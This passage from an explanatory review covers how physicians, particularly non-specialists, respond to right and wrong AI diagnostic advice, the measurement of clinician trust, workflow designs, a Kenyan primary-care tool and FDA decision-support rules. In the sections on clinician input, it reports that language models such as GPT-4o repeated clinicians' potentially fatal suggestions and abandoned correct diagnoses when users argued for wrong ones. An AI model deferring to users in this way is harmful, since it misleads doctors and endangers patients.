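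Gaube and colleagues describe the physicians who accepted wrong advice both times as susceptible, and stress how much individuals vary. But chance accounts for most of the spread in the last two rows, so they are weak evidence for two types of physician. If every non-specialist had the same 62% probability of accepting a wrong diagnosis, 39% of them would accept two out of two, and 42% actually did. For radiologists, the same calculation gives 25%, and the actual figure was 28%. A hospital that used such a short test to screen out susceptible doctors would mostly be measuring chance.

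Years of practice were associated with higher accuracy among radiologists but not among the other physicians, which fits the idea that experience protects doctors mainly in their own field. Some of the mistakes also required specialist knowledge to detect. Wrong advice was especially damaging on two X-rays where the disease was in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lung. Radiologists learn to check these areas deliberately, while physicians from other fields may not know that disease there is easy to miss.

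The label on the advice made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

No group worked without advice, so we can't tell how many of the physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone. The researchers also chose some cases to test known weaknesses in reading X-rays, and told participants that the source of the advice performed about as well as experts. Ordinary AI errors may be easier to reject, at least for physicians who have seen the system fail before.

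In a second experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave physicians only correct advice, some with a mark on the X-ray and others without. Accuracy was highest when the advice came with a mark and an AI label, and the non-specialists benefited considerably. Since the advice was never wrong, the experiment measured how much marks help when advice is correct, but not how much harm they do when it is wrong. The non-specialists in the 2021 study accepted only 75% of correct advice, so explanations could help them accept more of it. But a mark that makes a correct diagnosis more convincing may do the same for a wrong one, and the 2021 study suggests that non-specialists would often be unable to tell the difference.

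### Is general medical training enough?

The main evidence that general training protects doctors from wrong AI advice is that such advice lowered the public's accuracy on moles but did not measurably lower primary care physicians' accuracy on rashes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable. The public chose between two answers and started at 70% accuracy, while the physicians could enter any of hundreds of diseases and started at 11.5%. The physicians therefore had less accuracy to lose and could give many more wrong answers that differed from the AI's. The comparison with students avoids this problem, but the difference was modest, and the measure does not separate knowledge from resistance to wrong advice.

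The X-ray experiment is better evidence because both groups judged the same cases and the scoring gave credit for doubt. All the participants were doctors, yet the non-specialists accepted most of the wrong advice, so general medical training did not protect them enough. Specialist training protected the radiologists better, but they still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses.

There is still a good argument for general training, because both experiments withheld most of what a family doctor would know about a patient. Xu and colleagues showed a photograph without even the patient's age, and Gaube and colleagues gave a short written history. In a real consultation, a family doctor may know that the rash appeared a week after the patient started a new medicine, and could reject "lymphoma" without knowing what early lymphoma looks like. Errors that conflict with the patient's history should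 be the easiest for a generalist to catch, but neither experiment tested them.

The photographs in the skin study give some support to this idea. People tended to do better than the AI when the photograph showed atypical symptoms or unexpected features, and the AI did better when the signs of disease were subtle. These are only impressions from selected examples, but they suggest that a non-specialist is more likely to notice an AI error caused by something unusual than one caused by misreading a fine detail.

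Knowing the disease also helps only if doctors can use that knowledge to predict the answer. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians, including general oncologists and residents, predicted whether treatment would keep patients' cancer under control. They predicted first alone and then with a model's prediction and a breakdown of how much each piece of patient data had contributed to it. With the model, the share of patients whose cancer would be controlled that specialists correctly identified rose from 68% to 83%, and the other physicians' share rose from 77% to 90%. Overall accuracy rose only from 57% to 65%, because the physicians also became slightly worse at identifying patients whose cancer would not be controlled. Specialists could barely answer this question themselves, so their training gave them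 little to check the model's advice against.

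## What studies of clinicians' trust have found

Doctors who can't check a piece of advice have to decide how far to trust the system that produced it. Many developers hope explanations will increase this trust, and many researchers have tested whether they do. But studies of trust measure at least three different things.

- Reported trust is what clinicians say in a questionnaire, for example by rating how strongly they agree with "I believe in the system".
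- Trust shown in behaviour, or reliance, is how far they follow the advice.
- Calibrated trust matches the system's accuracy, so that clinicians follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

A rise in reported trust isn't evidence of safety, because a questionnaire score doesn't depend on whether the AI was right. Adding explanations might raise the average rating from 3 to 4 out of 5, which would be good if doctors had been ignoring an excellent system but bad if they had been rightly suspicious of a poor one.

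A doctor's trust in an AI can also match its overall accuracy without helping the doctor catch errors. A family doctor may know that the AI diagnoses 80% of rashes correctly but not know which 20% it gets wrong. To catch errors, the doctor has to trust the AI less on the cases it gets wrong.

### What the reviews counted

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) found only ten studies of how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust, in a search that ended in March 2023. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, ten measured trust or a related attitude. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 33 assessments.

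| Review | Raised trust | Lowered trust | No effect | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | 24 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Explanations raised trust more often than they lowered it, but some of the studies are weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies they reviewed. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. One of the three that found no effect had two participants, and its main purpose was to develop a way of measuring trust.

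Lower trust can also be the better result. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which trust fell. In two of them, it fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, as it should if the explanation is useful. Counting increases in trust as successes would make those two studies look like failures.

In two of the studies that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, explanations did not affect trust and performance in the same way. In one, 41 physicians and pharmacists reviewed chemotherapy prescriptions. Explanations made them more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones. The other is the 2023 X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which all the advice was right. The marks on the X-rays made the non-specialists more accurate but had little or no effect on the trust they reported, so a questionnaire about trust would not have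 detected the benefit.

Few studies measure enough to show whether trust is deserved. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured what clinicians decided, but only five measured all three. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Among these, 41 relied on clinicians' own reports, 17 observed behaviour and only six measured calibration (some used more than one method). Strong, Rogers and colleagues warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence that clinicians rely on AI appropriately.

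The gap is even wider in studies that focus on explanations. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 user studies, most of them with medically trained participants. According to the review's lists, 29 studies measured trust, 23 measured performance and two measured reliance. Only five are listed under both trust and performance, and none under all three. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants.

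### Dermatologists who rarely changed their minds

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) measured both the reported trust and the behaviour of 223 people working in dermatology. Participants placed each of 24 skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". They then saw where a simulated AI, which gave no explanations, placed the lesion, and could change their answer. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which five of its 24 answers were wrong.

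Uptake of right advice was only 10.0%, and resistance to wrong advice was 85.6%. The published counts give these accuracies:

| | Decisions | Right at first | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 4,237 | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| AI wrong | 1,115 | 51.0% | 43.9% |
| All | 5,352 | 63.9% | 64.9% |

Someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 79%, so these dermatologists trusted it too little. Their caution didn't protect them well from its errors either, since they gave up 14% of their right answers after wrong advice and only 10% of their wrong answers after right advice. By the break-even formula, the advice helps only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time.

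The scoring explains part of this. Answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who became less sure of a right answer could be marked wrong without adopting the AI's answer. Becoming less sure of a wrong answer earned no credit.

Each extra point of trust in the AI that participants reported, on a five-point scale, was associated with about five percentage points more uptake and seven percentage points less resistance. Participants with more trust were more willing to follow the AI in general, but there was no sign that they were better at choosing when to follow it.

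The link was also weak. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in uptake and 21% of the variation in resistance, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures appear to be correlations (0.24 and 0.21) that were not squared. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the task, so those who had often followed the AI may have reported more trust as a result.

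More experienced participants trusted the AI less, followed less of its correct advice and resisted more of its wrong advice, but they were no more accurate, with or without its help. These results don't apply directly to non-specialists, who have less reason to stand by their first answer. Küper and colleagues compare their results with those of an earlier experiment in which members of the public assigned artworks to periods. The public followed more correct advice than the dermatologists did and resisted less wrong advice. A family doctor assessing an unfamiliar rash might fall somewhere between the two groups.

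### Intensive care doctors and unsafe advice

An explanation can help a doctor reject bad advice only if the doctor looks at it. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care doctors looked while treating simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors were working in their own field, in which they had two months to 14 years of experience.

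The study took place in a hospital simulation suite with a mannequin in the bed, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients. For each one, the doctor first prescribed the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen then displayed the AI's recommended doses, and the doctor confirmed or changed the prescription. The researchers had invented the six recommendations, of which four were safe and two were extreme over- or underdoses.

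The same screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended doses were than the alternatives;
- the predicted effect of the change in dose on the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five pieces of patient data that had contributed most;
- the three past cases that had influenced the model most in training.

Eye-tracking glasses counted doctors' fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Fixations lasted about the same time on the chart, the monitor and the AI displays, so the counts are a fair guide to how long doctors looked at each.

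| Mean fixations per scenario (95% interval) | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (593 to 814) | 962 (861 to 1,063) |
| Explanations | 75 (59 to 90) | 94 (77 to 111) |

Doctors looked at the screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, so they evidently noticed that something was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of this increase to the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations rose by 25%, which could be due to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the study was too small to detect a difference in fixations on the explanations, so it doesn't show that doctors ignored them when the advice was unsafe.

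To measure the AI's influence, the team calculated how far each doctor moved from the first dose towards the recommended one:

(final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose).

A result of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The doctors rejected unsafe dosing advice significantly more often than safe advice, but the number of fixations had no clear link with the AI's influence, whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

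Studying the explanations might not have helped because, for a given patient, they were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The doctors probably recognised the danger from the dose itself. A doctor from another field who doesn't know the usual dose of a vasopressor would have seen no sign of the error in either the dose or the explanation. The experiment shows that specialists can reject extreme advice without much help from explanations, but it is a poor test of whether an informative explanation would help.

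The study gives a good reason to distrust questionnaires. After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. They also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI displays as when looking at the patient, chart and monitor. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have given the AI less attention than the fixation counts suggest.

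Nagendran and colleagues also cite an experiment with non-clinicians by Shafti and colleagues. Advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. If doctors behave the same way, seeing an explanation may increase their trust even when they don't evaluate it.

### Prior attitudes and agreement

Clinicians' general attitude to AI affects how they respond to a particular system. Eleven studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues measured attitudes beforehand, and in ten of them attitudes influenced whether clinicians accepted the AI's advice. None tested whether attitudes also affected performance. In the dermatology experiment, a general tendency to trust technology was associated with more trust in the AI, higher uptake and lower resistance. Enjoying technology or feeling in control of it made no measurable difference.

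Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, studied how trust developed during single sessions. They interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for a Danish online clinic, while each tried a model on four invented patients. The model predicted which of four treatments a patient needed, such as treatment for depression or social phobia. It showed how certain each prediction was and which questionnaire answers counted for and against it.

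The psychologists first considered what the model might do for them, then tried to follow its reasoning, weighed the risks and finally decided when they would use it. Agreement with their own opinion mattered throughout. One said that their trust had grown "because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", and added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Similarly, in the three-phase melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnosis averaged 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with it and 4.8 when they didn't.

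Judging a system by whether it agrees with you is reasonable if you are usually right, but risky otherwise. If a family doctor suspects eczema when the patient has lymphoma, an AI that makes the same mistake will gain the doctor's trust.

The explanations did help the psychologists notice something they had missed. One invented patient was afraid of bridges and heights but had low scores on the main questionnaires. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation highlighted the patient's answer that they had a phobia, which several psychologists had overlooked. They could check that answer in the record immediately. However, the explanation helped them correct their own mistake rather than the model's, and the study did not deliberately include wrong advice. The study had five participants, all assessing the kind of patient they see every day, so it can suggest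 how trust forms but not how often, and it doesn't cover non-specialists.

### The risk of the decision and facts about the system

*When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on trust, which surveyed 420 generalists, all family or internal medicine physicians in the United States. Each read about a 33-year-old woman and an imaginary AI tool called MedAssist. In one version she had symptoms of depression, and the decision was whether to prescribe an antidepressant. In the other she had symptoms of ADHD, and the decision was whether to refer her for an assessment.

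The researchers treated the prescription as the riskier decision. Physicians who faced it agreed less that they could trust MedAssist to be consistent, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, and said they relied more on their own examination. These differences are small and come from exploratory analyses. The two versions also involved different diseases, so risk may not be the only reason. Similarly, the Danish psychologists would let the model send clear cases on to an interview, but they opposed letting it turn patients away and did not trust it to make a diagnosis.

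Kim and colleagues also varied how much they told the physicians about the tool. Half read five sentences, and half read ten, which added where its developers had trained it, on what data, and how well it performed. The extra facts had no significant effect on confidence or on how effective the tool seemed. Clinicians expect information to matter more. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its output increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. The two results don't contradict each other, since knowing where a tool comes from is different from understanding its output, but clinicians may be wrong about what would change their trust.

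Physicians who had used AI before, or knew it well, agreed more that MedAssist had improved their confidence and the care they gave, but they did not report more trust in the tool. The survey ran from May 2023 to January 2024, when only 19% of participants had used AI in their clinical practice, so physicians familiar with AI may be a very different group today.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing non-specialists working with AI, although family doctors routinely treat depression. But it measured only what physicians said they thought and would do. Because the case had no established right answer, we also can't tell whether the physicians who trusted MedAssist less were right to.

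### Experience of errors

Clinicians who see a system make mistakes can lose more trust in it than its accuracy warrants. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw an error, even though the system was still performing as well as expected. The Danish psychologists reacted more mildly. When they disagreed with a prediction after using the model for some time, they were cautious about that case but did not give up on the system.

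Almost nobody has studied how clinicians' trust in AI develops over months of use. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only one followed clinicians' decisions over time, and it did so for two weeks. None examined the effect of giving clinicians feedback on performance.

This gap matters most for non-specialists, because an error can't lower a doctor's trust until the doctor learns of it. A dermatologist may recognise on sight that a diagnosis of eczema is wrong, but a family doctor will usually find out only from a biopsy or a specialist's letter. Patients whom the AI has wrongly reassured are the least likely to have a biopsy or see a specialist.

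## Ways of working that make the check more effective

Doctors who seldom learn when the AI was wrong can't count on experience to teach them when to doubt it. But a clinic can change whether the doctor or the AI answers first, what information the AI receives, how the screen presents its advice, and what happens when the doctor and the AI disagree. Researchers have tried several of these changes, though few of the experiments involved non-specialists or reported results separately for right and wrong advice.

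### Who answers first

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and the AI's answer can't influence that first impression. This takes a little time, and people who have committed to an answer may be slower to give it up. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own made little difference to accuracy.

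*From tool to teammate*, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, found some advantage in consulting the AI first. In the trial, 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases each. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response and could revise.

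Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when the AI came second and 85% when it came first. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The trial is weak evidence that early advice improves checking. The AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made physicians follow it more would probably have raised their scores, and the trial did not separate right advice from wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's response, but fell in 12.

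When physicians answered first, the AI received their answers along with instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its output, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's advice may have helped less when it came second because it partly repeated what the physician had just written.

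*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) compared giving scorers AI suggestions from the start with giving them only at review. Eight professional sleep scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. In two sessions, the AI's suggestions were visible from the start. In the other two, the scorers first marked the recording themselves, then reviewed it with the suggestions. One session of each kind included explanations.

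Compared with help from the start, help at review brought the total number of arousals closer to the clinic's own count and reduced undercounting by about 24 percentage points. Sessions also took about twice as long, with a median of 66 minutes instead of 36 with explanations, and 38 instead of 18 without. However, each session used a different patient's recording, which may account for some of these differences.

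The clinic's count also came from the kind of annotations that the AI had learned to reproduce. Kraft and colleagues therefore made a second, consensus reference from the arousals on which the scorers and the clinic's expert tended to agree. Against this reference, reviewing with AI brought no overall gain. Based on the published counts, each scorer added an average of about 13 arousals that matched the consensus and 34 that did not. Scorers rarely deleted anything, so the review mostly added the AI's suggestions to their own marks. The consensus included the scorers' own unaided marks, which favours working without AI, but the result still suggests that asking scorers to review the AI's suggestions doesn't guarantee that they will assess them critically.

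### Why the AI should not receive the doctor's answer

A second opinion is most useful when it could have differed from the first. If the AI is given the doctor's diagnosis, its agreement may just be repetition.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how 21 versions of eight language models responded to clinician input on 61 published hospital cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then with a poor list that left out the correct diagnosis and included harmful steps. The researchers instructed the models to do their own analysis. No clinicians took part, so the experiment did not measure what a doctor would do after seeing the AI's response.

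When given the poor list, the models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o did so 29.8 points less often. Some of the models that reasoned longest before answering showed almost no drop. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions in at least one of 20 runs, and 30% of them in more than half of the runs. The expert's list raised inclusion of the correct diagnosis by 20.4 points, although some of that gain came from simply repeating the list.

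An invented example shows how giving an AI the doctor's diagnosis affects its second opinion. Suppose a family doctor's first diagnosis is right for 40 of 100 patients, and an AI working alone is right 80% of the time, whether or not the doctor is. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong diagnosis a quarter of the time. Suppose also that an AI given the doctor's diagnosis repeats it in 30% of cases and diagnoses the rest as it would alone.

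| Out of 100 patients | AI works alone | AI receives the doctor's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree and are right | 32 | 34 |
| Both agree and are wrong | 3 | 20 |
| They disagree and the doctor is wrong | 57 | 40 |
| They disagree and the doctor is right | 8 | 6 |

When the AI makes its diagnosis without seeing the doctor's, a diagnosis they agree on is right 91% of the time. When the AI is given the doctor's diagnosis, this falls to 63%, and the number of wrong diagnoses they agree on rises from 3 to 20. The doctor can't notice the change, because agreement looks the same whether the AI reached the diagnosis independently or repeated the doctor's.

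Software can easily hide the doctor's diagnosis from the AI. The doctor records a diagnosis, the software sends the case to the AI without it, and the screen then shows both the doctor's and the AI's answers. The doctor still gets the benefit of committing first, and the AI has no diagnosis to copy. An image classifier that receives only a photograph already works this way. A language model needs more care, because the notes may include the doctor's suspicion, and even a neutral history contains only what the doctor thought to ask.

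If the AI must have the doctor's view, it helps to tell the AI that the doctor is unsure. Lopez and colleagues tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning. The poor list had lowered GPT-5's inclusion of the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement closed this gap. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

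### Pauses, doubts and warnings

Some interfaces try to make people think before they accept advice, by delaying the advice or requiring them to give their own answer first. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced over-reliance. But they may also make people reject more correct advice, so a clinic needs to know both effects.

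A delay may help little if the person has nothing useful to do during it. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on every item, yet they accepted most of the AI's wrong advice. Concept correction gives people something to do during the pause, but about a third of those who had the option in the email and sparrow experiments never used it.

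Another approach is to show reasons for doubt. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether the AI was right or wrong. In another experiment it cites, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Readers can find an inconsistency for themselves, but they can't tell from a disagreement alone who is mistaken.

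Showing the AI's uncertainty should help to the extent that the AI is less certain when it is wrong. In the X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, the AI's confidence scores only modestly predicted which findings were correct, so a high score gave little reassurance, although a low one was still a reason for caution.

Ventura and colleagues tested whether it helps to disclose an AI's limits in advance. They showed 418 adults in the UK, none of them recruited as clinicians, 15 predictions about skin lesions, each with a reliability score and a heat map. Before starting, one group saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output. Of the introductions tested, only this warning affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's accuracy, and only in about half of the analyses.

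The particular predictions that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched accuracy, while the introductions accounted for about 3%. The researchers found no evidence that people became better at judging the AI over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them the true diagnoses. The study measured ratings, not decisions, so we can't tell whether the warning made people reject wrong advice or accept correct advice less often. However, a warning about blurred photographs at least describes something a family doctor can check.

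### Separate advice from each data source

Many systems combine several kinds of data. A skin AI might use both a photograph and the patient's history but return only "lymphoma". If it also showed the diagnosis each source suggested on its own, a family doctor might notice that the photograph pointed to lymphoma but the history pointed to eczema.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this idea outside medicine. The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or judging used cars but did not work in the trade. Each judged whether the price was reasonable in 16 advertisements, and the AI was right on 12 of them. Everyone saw the AI's overall advice. Some also saw separate advice based on the photographs and on the technical details, and some saw written explanations.

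| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without and with written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Without and with separate advice | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |
| Separate advice, sources agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate advice, sources disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Written explanations made people follow correct advice more often, and the small drop in how often they overrode wrong advice could be due to chance. Separate advice had a similar benefit but made people significantly less likely to override wrong advice. Separate advice therefore helps only if the AI is right more than about 55% of the time, according to the break-even formula.

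The whole effect came from cases where the two sources agreed. People took the agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the advertisements so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its sources agreed. The same language model had also produced both pieces of advice, so they could share mistakes. When the sources disagreed, people behaved as if they had not noticed.

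In a real medical system, disagreement between sources may well predict errors, and doctors might learn to use it. The researchers suggest showing separate advice only when the sources conflict, which would avoid the false reassurance. The screen would also need a note on what a conflict means, since participants had no reason to treat it as a warning. A family doctor would benefit most from knowing when the history is the source that doesn't fit, because that is the part they can judge.

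### AI as the checker of the doctor

All of these designs leave the doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. In AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, the AI checks the clinician's work instead. The clinician takes the history, orders tests, and enters a diagnosis and treatment. At each stage, GPT-4o reads the record in the background and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. Red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

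*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. The 106 clinicians were clinical officers, who treat patients of all ages after three years of study and a one-year internship. Penda randomly gave about half of them access to the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed the records of 5,666 visits.

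Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 7% to 18%). Judging from the published figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. These results come from generalists treating real patients, unlike nearly all the other evidence.

The clinicians still had to decide whether a warning was right, and at first many ignored the warnings. Early in the study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as among clinicians whose warnings were hidden. The share fell to 20% after Penda coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The clinicians complied more, but Korom and colleagues do not report how often clinicians resisted mistaken warnings, so the study can't show whether they became better at telling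 good warnings from bad ones.

The reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last diagnosis warning was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. The colours were informative, but green did not rule out an error. GPT-4o was one of the models most easily swayed in the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, so it may have missed some errors because it was given the clinician's diagnosis. Instructions to look for mistakes may have reduced this problem. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so some of the "errors" in green visits may be differences of opinion.

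The median visit was longer with AI Consult (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The tool also led clinicians to write longer notes. Since the reviewers saw only the notes, some of the improvement may have been in documentation rather than care. Safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer course. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

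Fewer errors did not clearly lead to better health. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI support and 2.0% without, according to the medical news site ReachMD, although clinicians' decisions improved. If the two groups were about equal in size, chance could shift this difference by roughly 0.6 points either way, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Most primary care patients recover within two weeks anyway, and a missed skin lymphoma would rarely show up that soon.

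### Referral or a test when doctor and AI disagree

A non-specialist who disagrees with the AI often can't tell which of them is right. Arguing with the AI is a poor way to find out, because whether it changes its answer depends more on the model than on which diagnosis is correct. When Lopez and colleagues argued for the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o always changed its wrong answer, but it also changed a right answer 97% of the time when they argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering rarely changed their answer in either case.

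A specialist or a biopsy can show whether the AI is right. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Kenyan clinician, Njeri, who says that a child "would have just gone home" without AI Consult. Njeri referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. This single case doesn't show how often such referrals are needed.

In the invented example, if the doctor referred every patient on whom the doctor and the AI disagreed, an AI working without the doctor's diagnosis would lead to 65 referrals per 100 patients and leave 3 of the doctor's 60 mistakes uncaught. An AI given the diagnosis would lead to only 46 referrals but leave 20 mistakes uncaught. The second system would look more efficient because it produced fewer disagreements, even though it missed more mistakes.

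No health service could refer two thirds of its patients with rashes. A more realistic rule would be to refer patients when one of the two diagnoses is dangerous and treatment for the other would leave it untreated, as with lymphoma and eczema. The doctor would treat other patients and re-examine them after a few weeks. This rule doesn't require the doctor to know which diagnosis is right. It would need its own trial, which should count both missed diseases and unnecessary referrals.

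### When AI errors become rare

The more accurate an AI is, the less often a doctor's doubts about it are justified. Suppose a doctor uses an AI 100 times a year and doubts half of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the AI is right 80% of the time, 10 of the doctor's 18 doubts a year are justified. If it is right 98% of the time, only one of about 11 is. A doctor whose doubts nearly always turn out to be wrong will probably stop acting on them, and may stop checking the AI's answers.

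One of the scorers in the sleep study did something like this within a few hours. In the last session, where the AI's suggestions were on the screen from the start, this scorer checked only the places that the AI had marked. They finished in five minutes, compared with a median of 18, and matched the clinic's count better than anyone else in that session. The shortcut worked because the AI happened to do well on that recording, but it would have missed every arousal that the AI missed. The same scorer said that the AI marked 95% of arousals correctly, but on the two recordings with a consensus, about two thirds of its marks did not match the consensus.

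This is one person, and Kraft and colleagues did not set out to study vigilance. Months of use would be a better test. Using AI as the checker may avoid some of the problem, since the clinician has to examine the patient and reach a diagnosis before there is anything to check. AI Consult also showed no sign of making its users careless over the eleven weeks of the Nairobi study. The share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the warnings, and hardly changed among the others.

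Clinics that keep doctors checking the AI's advice could occasionally give them practice cases in which that advice is wrong, and tell them the true diagnosis straight afterwards. This would give doctors the feedback that patients' records seldom provide, and let the clinic measure how many errors they catch. The practice cases would have to include the mistakes the system actually makes, because a doctor who learns to spot obvious mistakes may be no better prepared for an early lymphoma that the AI calls eczema.

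## Whether safety rules should count on explanations

A clinic that ran practice cases would know how many of the AI's errors its doctors catch. The US test for exempting software and the EU's AI Act both count on doctors to catch some errors, but neither sets a minimum share.

### The US test of independent review

In the United States, the FDA generally regulates software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. Congress created an exception in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on this exception, lists four conditions that software must meet:

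1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

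Software that meets all four conditions does not count as a device, so its maker can sell it without FDA clearance, and the doctor's review in effect replaces the regulator's.

The first condition excludes most of the systems described so far. The FDA counts any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, including dermatology photographs. A program that analyses the photograph of the rash is therefore a device, even if it only lists possible diagnoses, and it remains one if it adds a heat map or a list of findings.

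However, a language model might qualify for the exception if it works from a text description typed by the family doctor, such as "dry, reddish patches around the hips for a year". The FDA makes the same distinction in radiology, where it is lenient towards software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings but not towards software that analyses the scan itself. But the radiologist's findings come from an expert. A family doctor who has never learned to recognise the fine wrinkling of early lymphoma won't type it in, so the software can't take it into account.

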